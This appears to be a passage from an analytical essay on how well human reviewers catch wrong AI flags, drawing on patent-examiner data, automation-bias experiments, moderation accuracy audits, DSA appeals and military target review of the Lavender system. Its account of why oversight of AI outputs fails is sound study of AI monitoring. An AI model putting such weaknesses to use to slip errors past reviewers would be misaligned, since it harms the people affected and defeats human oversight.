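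Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the office had finished with by July 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions across grades, so an examiner who was always lenient could not distort the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, which makes it unlikely that senior examiners received better inventions.

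Examiners' grant rates rose after each promotion. The average rate was 68 percent, and examiners' rates were 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7. After controlling for years of experience, the increase was 10.3 points. Promoted examiners also appeared to search less for earlier inventions, and they less often objected that an invention was obvious, which takes especially long to establish.

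A higher grant rate could mean that senior examiners make more mistakes or that they reject fewer good inventions. An approval rate likewise does not show what share of errors a reviewer catches. To distinguish the two explanations, Frakes and Wasserman looked at American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by grade 14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those granted by grade 7 examiners. The extra patents were therefore worse than average, although a foreign refusal does not prove that any particular American patent was invalid.

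The main rival explanation for the rise in grant rates is reduced supervision. Examiners near the top of the scale gain the right to sign off their own work, so they might be getting lazier rather than busier. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no formal change in oversight. Within a grade, the rate tended to fall again over the years, as if examiners were learning to find good objections in the time they had, until the next promotion shortened it. Shirking would not obviously explain that pattern. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) call it "a very challenging statistical exercise" to separate promotion from experience, especially at the lower grades, where examiners rarely stay long, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

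Less time produced more grants because of a rule of patent law. An examiner must grant an application unless they can give a reason for refusing it, and a grant needs almost no written justification. Without that rule, less time might have produced random errors in both directions. The moderator who needed four steps to de-rank content and two to remove it also chose the option that took less work when under pressure.

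### When more time would not help

Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to investigate. An analyst who can open the underlying intelligence, look for a second source or ask a colleague may well find a mistake in ten minutes that they would miss in one. But a reviewer who has only a satellite image from several years ago can't learn from it that the building has since become a school, even in ten minutes.

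Sometimes more time would not change a reviewer's decision, because the rule already determines it. Miguel was offended by the statement that autistic people should be sterilised, but Facebook's policy at the time required him to leave it up because autism was not a protected characteristic. More time would not have helped with the 20-second Lavender check either, because it covered only the target's sex. The officer who described it did only dozens a day, and 60 such checks take 20 minutes. Unless his other duties filled the rest of his shift, the army's instructions explain the short checks better than a lack of time does.

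More time may also cost more than it saves. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the Patent Office was right not to examine applications very closely, because few patents ever matter and courts can examine those few later. Wasserman and Frakes disputed this with their own data in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019). They estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million, according to the legal review site Jotwell.

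Lemley would save careful review for the cases that matter most, as would the Israeli officer who thought verification worthwhile for a senior commander but not for a junior militant. But nobody can reverse a strike, whereas a court can cancel a bad patent years later. The people harmed by a mistaken strike also don't get to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Delay has real risks in war, since a target may move or attack first, and some nominations will justify a fast decision. Those urgent cases give little support to a short check for everyone on a list of tens of thousands.

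### The prediction for target review

If nominations arrive faster while the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers with little time to spare will probably check each one less thoroughly. They will tend to keep the checks that take seconds, such as whether a name matches or a required box is filled in, and drop those that require opening another file. If they can choose the order of their work, nominations with conflicting evidence will wait longest.

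Whether haste leads to more approvals depends on how much work each option takes. If an officer can approve with one click but must write an explanation or call a superior to reject, haste should raise the approval rate and let more wrong nominations through. If the software blocks approval until two independent sources are on file, haste should leave more nominations undecided, unless officers find a way to fill in the second source without checking it. By this reasoning, an increase in workload would have done more damage after the reported wartime reduction from two required pieces of human intelligence to one than under the old rule.

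The size of the effect is unknown. Even in compound tools, one of the least complex fields that Frakes and Wasserman list, the allowance fell only from 19.7 hours to 10.2, and their results don't cover the range between an hour and 20 seconds. An army could find out from its own records by comparing the same officers' decisions on busy and quiet days, if it assigned nominations without regard to difficulty. To learn whether the extra approvals were mistakes, it would need a second team to review a sample with more time and without seeing the first decision, much as the European and Japanese offices did for American patents.

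## How often reviewers catch a wrong flag

If haste or a badly designed process leads officers to approve more nominations, the harm depends on how many of the extra approvals are mistakes. The catch rate is the most direct measure of this. No armed force has published one, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which people check advice from a machine or from something presented as one.

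### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose officers review 1,000 nominations and wrongly reject 5 percent of the correct ones. The table compares catch rates of 30 and 80 percent with approving everything, both when the software is wrong 10 percent of the time and when it is wrong half the time.

| Wrong nominations | Catch rate | Wrong approvals | Correct approvals | Share of approvals that are correct |
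|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No review | 100 | 900 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 30% | 70 | 855 | 92.4% |
| 100 | 80% | 20 | 855 | 97.7% |
| 500 | No review | 500 | 500 | 50.0% |
| 500 | 30% | 350 | 475 | 57.6% |
| 500 | 80% | 100 | 475 | 82.6% |

With the better software, raising the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch from 30 to 80 percent reduces the number of people or places approved by mistake from 70 to 20. The share of approvals that are correct rises by only about five points.

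The weaker review stops 30 wrong nominations but also rejects 45 correct ones. It is worth keeping only if a mistaken attack is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target, as most people would presumably agree it is.

With the worse software, the same reviewers let 350 wrong nominations through. A weak review can therefore seem adequate for as long as the software is good. In general, if *f* is the false rejection rate and *c* the catch rate, the ratio of correct to wrong nominations changes as follows:

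ratio after review = ratio before review × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *c*)

At a 30 percent catch rate the multiplier is 1.36, so a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes about 12 to 1. At 80 percent it is 4.75. If the catch rate *c* equals the false rejection rate *f*, the multiplier is 1 and review leaves the ratio unchanged, as would be expected from an officer who rejected one in twenty nominations at random. A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every wrong flag.

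### The West Point experiment

In the most relevant experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In each round they gave an answer, usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

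Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. On these figures, the cadets seem very hard to mislead but somewhat too reluctant to accept correct advice.

Both conclusions are doubtful because of the denominators used. The cadets' 3.9 percent is 20 out of 516 trials, which appear to be all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. (The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 easier rounds would have had it.) In a separate analysis of the trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

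The cadets' catch rate still can't be taken as 91.7 percent, because participants counted as following the advice only if they switched to it. Someone who had already made the same mistake couldn't switch, and so seems to count as having rejected the wrong advice. This could have happened often among the civilians, who got only 52 percent right in practice, about what they would have got by guessing. The cadets got 77 percent right.

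The 45 percent figure has a similar problem. It apparently counts participants as rejecting correct advice whenever they did not change their answer, even if their first answer was already right. So the experiment does not show that future officers would reject nearly half of all good nominations. The difference between cadets and civilians is better supported, although training may not be the reason for it.

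Cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the result also suggests that officers would rely more on Lavender after hearing that it had been right in 90 percent of a sample.

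Holbrook, Holman and colleagues got a very different result in a simulation of drone strikes (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, disagreeing at random half the time. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67 percent in an online experiment with 423.

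Part of the gap arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's answer against. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident in their first answer than those who kept theirs. But participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. An officer who can open the intelligence behind a nomination is closer to the cadets' position, while one who sees only a name and a score has even less to go on than Holbrook's participants.

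### When the flag comes first

In both experiments, people made up their own minds before they saw the advice. In a review queue, reviewers see the flag first and then decide whether to disagree with it. Psychologists would expect this order to lower the catch rate because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested people on a task similar to a moderation queue. They showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and asked, "Is this correct?" The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling mistakes, such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures copied from the wrong cell of the table. When the figure was in the right place but broke one of the rules for what counted, they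 caught only 31 percent, although the rules were on the screen.

In target review, a misspelled name or a wrong grid reference should be fairly easy for reviewers to catch. A man who works for Hamas, but as a policeman, is a harder case, because everything in his file may be accurate and the mistake lies in applying the criterion.

Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. As a result, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy barely changed. This supports the prediction that officers will approve more nominations if rejecting one takes more work. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, but four of the seven scored figures contained errors, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. On a list that is 90 percent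 right, the same suspicion would lead officers to reject many more correct nominations.

The cleanest comparison of the two orders comes from medicine, and its result goes against the expectation. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent to 60, 50 and then zero.

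In the last block every piece of advice was wrong, so a participant's accuracy was also their catch rate. Participants who saw the advice first caught 64.6 percent of the errors, and those who judged first caught 52.1 percent, where guessing would have caught 50 percent. With only 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that seeing the advice first is better. But the result is a real problem for anyone who hopes to fix the review by making officers write down their own opinion first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants, who had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

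Other experiments leave little doubt that people make more mistakes when they see wrong advice before deciding. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants used scanning results to pick out a terrorist from several people. Nobody working alone chose person C, but 35 percent did when an AI had named C. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested decisions about tutoring, people who received wrong AI suggestions made more mistakes than people who received none.

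Radiologists did even worse. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review article, describes an experiment in which software sometimes gave mammogram readers a deliberately wrong category. When the software was correct, readers were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers were right 19.8 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. The true catch rates may be a little higher, because a reader could reject the software's category and still pick another wrong one.

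*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure that sounds much more reassuring, but it isn't the share of the AI's mistakes that got through. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In 7 percent of the assisted estimates (38 of 560), an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side along with the AI. The 560 include the many estimates for which the AI was right, so the figure is useful for measuring how often the AI did damage overall. The AI also improved the experts' average accuracy.

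Half of the images came with a 10-second limit. These reversals were equally frequent with and without the limit (19 each), but the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to rule out an effect on frequency, and a countdown may feel quite different from a long queue.

### Whether flags mislead reviewers or help them

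*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), a commercial study of AI-made advertisements, shows how hard it can be to tell whether reviewers are trusting wrong flags or being helped to find real errors. Five staff members checked short video ads for errors, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. Software flagged possible errors, and the reviewers accepted or rejected each flag. On 60 of the ads, they marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes. Two reviewers later checked the same ads with the flags hidden and marked 26 percent. One of the two had already seen these ads with flags, and that reviewer's rate fell from 57 percent to 19 percent.

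Spending more time did not make up for the lack of flags. Reviews without flags were usually shorter, so Agarwaal and colleagues looked separately at those that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median for reviews with flags. Reviewers in this group marked only 35 percent of scenes, compared with 65 percent when the same ads had flags. They evidently did not look where the software would have placed flags.

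Reviewers accepted 75 percent of the product flags, but only 46 percent of flags were right in a separate test on scenes that people had labelled without seeing any flags. This could mean that the flags persuaded reviewers to see errors that weren't there. Agarwaal and colleagues point out, however, that the reviewed ads probably contained more errors than the test scenes, since the software flagged 70 percent of the reviewed ads and 47 percent of the test scenes. If it was equally good at telling good scenes from bad in both sets, about 84 percent of its flags on the reviewed ads would have been right. Accepting 75 percent would then not show that reviewers trusted the flags too much, and the reviewers without flags would have missed most of the errors.

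Nobody established which flags on the reviewed ads were right, so the study can't show how often reviewers caught a wrong one. An army that compared its officers' decisions with and without the software would have the same problem. A large difference would show that nominations influence officers, but not whether they make the officers' decisions worse.

### Professionals and real moderators

Many of these experiments used members of the public who had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested experts this way, and they found a much weaker bias than the other six. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors also relied on wrong suggestions less than paid online participants did.

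This is a good reason not to apply the worst figures directly to intelligence officers. But the mammogram readers and physicians were also doing work close to their own jobs, and they often followed bad advice. Expertise probably helps most when the expert has enough evidence to contradict the machine, so it is of little use to an experienced analyst who has 20 seconds and one permitted check.

Experiments with working content moderators are rare. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues tested whether explaining why a post might be hateful made moderators faster. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4 percent, while generic ones had no effect and were often ignored. This result is about speed, and faster decisions may be better or worse. Platforms could easily test whether flags improve decisions by hiding them from some moderators and comparing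 both groups' decisions with those of a careful panel.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is a poor way to measure how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent, and some of its work contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, much like an officer who confirms only that a target is male.

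### When wrong flags are rare

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of the items they were looking for when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more when the item appears in a tenth of images or fewer. Wrong names reportedly also made up a tenth of the sample from Lavender that Israeli intelligence staff checked.

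People seem to miss rare items mostly because they become less ready to answer "it's there", not because they are tired or careless. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated this readiness from people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. When the item became rare, readiness fell sharply but ability did not change consistently. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no significant difference from novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the true average may be lower.

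Wrong nominations are rare, and reviewing officers usually approve. An officer equally ready to approve or reject might catch 77 percent of wrong nominations and wrongly reject 23 percent of correct ones. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, if the same officer demanded stronger evidence before rejecting, those rates would fall to 44 percent and 5 percent. For 1,000 nominations of which 100 are wrong, this change would reduce total mistakes from 230 to 101 but increase the number of wrong nominations approved from 23 to 56.

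The shift towards approval is partly reasonable. If nine out of ten nominations are correct and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an officer should reject only when the evidence favors an error by more than nine to one. But if a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the officer should reject whenever the evidence favors an error at all. The danger is that officers will adopt the first standard because rejection has become unusual, even though no one has decided that the two mistakes are equally bad.

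Two findings make the prediction less certain. The shift is stronger when people learn after every answer whether they were right, and an officer who approves a strike may never find out. In some sorting tasks without such feedback, people instead began to count borderline cases as examples of the rare category, though Caruso and colleagues note that this has not reliably happened in visual search. People also tend to rely on accurate machines less than they should, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the physicians were right 81 percent of the time when working with an AI that was 90 percent accurate.

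Even so, a catch rate from a moderation queue of mostly harmless posts is probably too optimistic for target review. Many moderation queues are like this, especially queues of user reports. Moderators working through them routinely reject flags and rarely see a real violation, so they are more likely to overlook violations than to approve wrong flags. Officers who believe a target list is 90 percent right will tend towards approval. A queue that contains only posts the classifier scored very highly would be a fairer comparison.

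*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. The only one that helped was short bursts in which the item was common and people learned whether each answer was right. An army could copy this by giving reviewers batches of old nominations that it knows to be wrong. The bursts also produced more false alarms, which here would mean that reviewers rejected more correct nominations.

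Officers may also fail to notice when the list becomes less accurate. Only 12.5 percent of the physicians mentioned, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, although by the end it was wrong every time. Lowering the threshold when targets run short, as the Israeli officer B. described, would normally add more wrong names to the list. If the share of wrong nominations rose from 10 to 50 percent and officers still caught 30 percent of them, the approval rate would fall only from 92.5 to 82.5 percent, while wrong approvals would rise from 70 to 350 per thousand nominations.

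## Accuracy scores and what an audit can show

Reviewers who don't notice that a machine has become less reliable probably won't notice that they are making more mistakes themselves. Platforms therefore audit a sample of reviewers' decisions and give each reviewer an accuracy score, which measures how often the auditor agrees with them. An army could audit target review in the same way. Israeli staff reportedly checked a sample from Lavender's list, but this was an audit of the software itself.

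### How a Facebook contractor scored its moderators

The best description of such a score comes from the Phoenix office of the contractor Cognizant, where Newton interviewed Miguel and his colleagues. Miguel made about 1,500 decisions a week, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 of them at random. A quality worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged the posts behind those decisions again. Facebook's own staff then rechecked some of the quality worker's decisions, and the score was based on both reviews.

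Miguel had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which one. If he rightly removed a post but cited the wrong rule, the auditor counted an error. The recorded reason would matter in target review too. If an officer rightly approves a militant as a target but records him as a commander when he is a junior member, whoever weighs the strike will overestimate its military value and may accept more civilian deaths.

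Facebook set an accuracy target of 95 percent. The Phoenix office usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92 percent when Newton's article appeared in February 2019. Moderators who scored below 95 percent risked losing their jobs.

Moderators therefore disputed individual errors. They could appeal to the quality worker, which they called "getting the point back", and some lobbied in person although the rules forbade it. One former quality worker said moderators had tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year, sometimes by waiting at his car. Barrett also found that such disputes took up time and made the workplace more unpleasant. The disputes probably also inflated the scores, because a moderator has good reason to contest a decision wrongly marked as an error but no reason to report an error the quality worker missed.

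### One wrong call in ten

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had given a worse figure in November 2018. In a note that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, he wrote that review teams made "the wrong call in more than 1 out of every 10 cases", depending on the type of content. Barrett applied that rate to the three million items reported each day and got 300,000 mistakes a day. This estimate is rough because Zuckerberg did not give the rate for each type of content. He also did not define a wrong call, so his figure may not be comparable with the 8 percent error rate in Phoenix.

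Facebook had meanwhile asked a group of outside experts to examine its measurements. Two Yale professors chaired the group, whose members were paid but were not Facebook employees (Princeton SPIA, 2019). In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, Plumb, Facebook's head of product policy research, reported the group's conclusion that the audit of reviewers was well designed "if executed as described". The experts had confidential information about Facebook's methods, but that condition matters because a quality worker in Phoenix may not follow even a sound method when an angry moderator is waiting outside.

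The group also asked Facebook to publish how accurate its enforcement was. Its parent company, Meta, began doing so in 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure as the share of removed posts that broke the rules. The first figures, which Social Media Today quotes, were more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. By mid-2026, they were about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

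Roughly one Facebook removal in eleven is therefore still a mistake. We can't conclude from this that reviewers haven't improved since 2018, because precision includes removals by software and leaves out every violation that stayed online.

The same mistakes can also look negligible when divided by a larger total. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. An army could likewise divide its mistakes by the whole population. If a tenth of the names on Lavender's list were wrong, they would still be less than 0.2 percent of Gaza's population of more than two million. That figure doesn't show how likely a name on the list is to be a mistake.

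### Agreement is not correctness

Miguel thought little of his own score. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton, and if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

Suppose a reviewer and an auditor each get 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right 81 percent of the time and both are wrong 1 percent of the time, so they agree on 82 percent of decisions. They agree on every decision if they make exactly the same mistakes, and on 80 percent if they never make the same mistake. A reviewer who is 90 percent accurate could score anywhere from 80 to 100 percent on the audit, depending on how many of the reviewer's mistakes the auditor also makes.

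People who work in the same office tend to interpret the rules the same way. Facebook's rules did not explicitly cover images of erotic choking, so a team leader in Phoenix decided that they could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. A moderator and a quality worker who both followed this invented rule would agree every time. Facebook's staff could notice this only if such an image turned up among the decisions they rechecked. For its precision figures, Meta may have two people label a post and a third settle any disagreement. This should remove careless mistakes, but not a misreading that all three have learned.

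A measurement can also change because auditors start labelling samples differently. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that included forbidden nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in labelling that resulted from better reviewer training and new review procedures.

Auditors of target reviews seem especially likely to repeat the first officer's mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks a man because he carries a phone that once belonged to a militant. If the auditor opens the same file and sees the same calls, the nomination will look correct. To find the mistake, the auditor needs something the first officer did not have, such as a recent photograph or a source who knows the man.

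### What 55 decisions can establish

Even a perfect auditor can learn only so much from a small sample. If *a* is the accuracy in the sample and *n* the number of decisions in it, the usual 95 percent margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

For 55 decisions at 92 percent accuracy, this gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The true accuracy could plausibly be 88 percent or 95 percent, and an employer can't tell which from the week's score.

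| Sample | Decisions audited | Margin at 92% |
|---|---|---|
| One moderator, one week | 55 | 7.2 points |
| One moderator, four weeks | 220 | 3.6 points |
| One moderator, 50 weeks | 2,750 | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 moderators, one week | 55,000 | 0.2 points |

A moderator whose true accuracy was 95 percent would make three or more errors in a sample of 55, and so miss the target, in just over half of all weeks. The same moderator would make four errors, for a score of 92.7 percent, in about 16 percent of weeks, and a colleague whose true accuracy was 88 percent would get that score in about 10 percent of weeks. Each sampled decision counted for almost two points, which helps explain why people argued over them.

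The last row is more encouraging, because audits of this size can measure the accuracy of an office, or a piece of software, much better than that of a person. Newton put the number of moderators in Phoenix at about 1,000, and if all their samples counted towards the office's score, chance can't explain why it kept missing the target. But a larger sample doesn't reveal shared mistakes, because it only measures agreement more exactly.

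### How a good score can go with a poor catch rate

An overall score also mixes two kinds of success, approving correct flags and rejecting wrong ones. With *p* again the share of flags that are correct, *f* the false rejection rate and *c* the catch rate, and assuming a faultless auditor,

accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

When nine in ten flags are correct, the catch rate counts for only a tenth of the accuracy score. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct flags and catches 40 percent of the wrong ones scores 89.5 percent, slightly less than the 90 percent they would score by approving every flag without looking. If 95 percent of flags were correct, approving everything would meet Facebook's target.

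TSPA, the professional body, advises platforms to count wrong removals, missed violations, wrong reasons and technical errors separately. It accepts that a lower overall score may be worthwhile if the most serious kind of error is prevented. An army could follow this advice by reporting wrong approvals separately, but it would need much bigger samples. If 90 percent of nominations were right, a sample of 55 would include only five or six wrong ones, and a catch rate of 40 percent calculated from so few has a margin of error of about 40 points. To reduce the margin to 10 points, auditors would need about 92 wrong nominations, which would mean rechecking about 920 decisions.

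It would take less work to plant about 92 nominations that the army knows are wrong among the real ones, provided the software blocked any strike on them. Officers might recognise crude fakes, so the planted cases would have to resemble the software's real mistakes.

### Appeals as a second check

An audit covers only the decisions the auditor samples. Appeals bring in people who know things the auditor does not, such as what a joke meant or where a photograph came from. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an outside body. It also requires platforms to publish the results.

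Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). It received about 2.25 million appeals against removals and restored 786,000 items. The overturn rate was about 35 percent of appeals, or 3.3 percent of all removals. Both rates are approximate because some of the appeals concerned earlier removals. Software made more than four-fifths of the removals, so neither rate measures human reviewers alone.

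Overturn rates vary widely. When users appealed, Facebook restored 55 percent of the items it had removed for nudity but only 12 percent of those it had removed as hateful. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, gives overturn rates of 46.2 percent at TikTok, 11.8 percent at Snapchat and 9.6 percent at YouTube. Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

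Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other services, found even more to correct. In the year covered by its *Transparency Report* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the cases where it could examine the content. The rate was 52 percent for posts the platforms had removed and 63 percent for posts they had left up.

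| Who decided the appeals | Period | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on removals in the EU | January to June 2025 | About 35% |
| TikTok | July to December 2025 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | July to December 2025 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | July to December 2025 | 9.6% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content examined | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |

This doesn't mean that platforms get a third or more of their decisions wrong. Users choose what to appeal, and those who think a removal was a mistake are more likely to appeal than those who knowingly broke the rules. Some users also file hopeless appeals, and a platform that receives many of them will have a low overturn rate however good its reviewers are. By Maynard's count, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for plainly unfounded complaints in half a year. The cases that reach an outside body come from people who have gone to even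 more trouble.

Because of this selection, a platform can report both a very high accuracy score and a high overturn rate. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025 but doesn't explain how TikTok measured it. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 20 of the removals, and nine appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 45 percent, but if the platform assumes the other 991 removals were right, it can also report 99.1 percent accuracy.

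Appeals miss many mistakes too. If Facebook's 2026 precision of 91 percent had applied to its EU removals in early 2025, about 2.1 million of them would have been wrong, and the 786,000 restorations would have corrected little more than a third of those. This estimate is rough, and Meta cautions that some restored posts were not errors. But it suggests that most people whose posts Facebook wrongly removed never got them back, even though they knew about the removal and could appeal for free.

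Outside reviewers also need access to the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe decided 72 percent of its cases by default, in the user's favor, because the platform had not sent the content. Such defaults probably explain why Maynard found that 85.5 percent of all outside decisions went against the platforms, compared with 59 percent when the centre examined the content.

### Auditing a target list

The reported audit of Lavender checked "several hundred" people, which is a reasonably large sample. If that means 300, a result of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. If the checkers were right about each person, the software was probably between 87 and 93 percent accurate. On a list of 37,000, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

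The audit told a commander more than a general impression of the software would. But it measured only the accuracy of the list, so it could not show which errors the reviewing officers would catch. It also could not show whether the software identified everyone equally well. If 30 of the 300 people had ratings just above the threshold, where the software was least sure, the margin of error for that group would be about 11 percentage points even if 27 of them were correctly identified.

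The result also applied only to the list as it stood then. If the army later lowered the threshold, the people it added had not been on the list the checkers sampled. The software could also become less accurate without anybody changing it, for instance when people fled their homes or gave their phones to others. Meta measures its accuracy continually, yet it reported that a bug more than doubled its wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

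An audit can go out of date at any time, so a new sample is needed whenever the army changes the threshold, the definition of a target or the data, and at short intervals in between. Checking 300 people for an hour each would take only 300 hours, and a second sample of the same size would very probably reveal a fall from 90 to 80 percent.

Platforms also have a warning system between audits. Before Meta launches a new automated tool, it records what the tool would have done and has people check the results. After the launch, it tracks how many users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed, and its engineers may investigate if the numbers look unusual. An army could run the same kind of trial before using a tool, but it would have no appeals to track afterward.

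### Who supplies the truth after a strike

A person killed by an army can't contest the nomination. Relatives can complain, but they rarely know why the army chose their house, and they can't see the file. The army has the file but may be unable to reach the site. An army that can't establish what happened will usually let its original decision stand, so its default is likely to be the reverse of the one in Europe's appeals system.

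Armies do assess the results of their attacks, but the assessment may not establish whether they hit the right person. A drone video can show that a missile hit the intended building, but it usually can't show that the man inside was the militant named in the file. An assessor who rechecks the file will find the same intelligence that produced the nomination. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, studied 228 American military investigations of civilian harm and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16 percent of them.

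Site visits can reveal that far more strikes killed civilians than official counts show. For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed 103 air strikes by the American-led coalition in three areas of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The journalists did not sample randomly from the whole country, and 103 strikes give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But even 12 percent, the low end of that margin, would be nearly 20 times the official rate.

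Civilian deaths don't prove that a nomination was wrong, since a strike on a genuine target can also kill bystanders. But in about half of the strikes that killed civilians, or about one in ten of all the strikes surveyed, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. Fighters may have left before the journalists arrived. A survey like this would also miss a wrongly nominated man if local people, too, mistook him for a fighter.

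The survey covered well under 1 percent of the coalition's strikes in Iraq. Repeating it for Lavender or Maven would be harder, because outsiders don't know which strikes hit targets nominated by a machine. Without the military's records, they could estimate how often strikes killed civilians but not how often the software or its reviewers were wrong.

### What audits of target review will probably find

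If an army audits its officers by having colleagues recheck approvals against the same files, it should expect accuracy scores in the 90s, regardless of what share of the wrong nominations the officers catch. Most nominations on a good list are correct, and the auditor will share many of the officer's mistakes about the rest. An auditor who marks an approval as wrong must also defend that judgment to the officer, and perhaps to a commander who ordered the strike, while nobody will complain about an auditor who agrees. Scores will therefore tend to drift upward even if the decisions don't improve.

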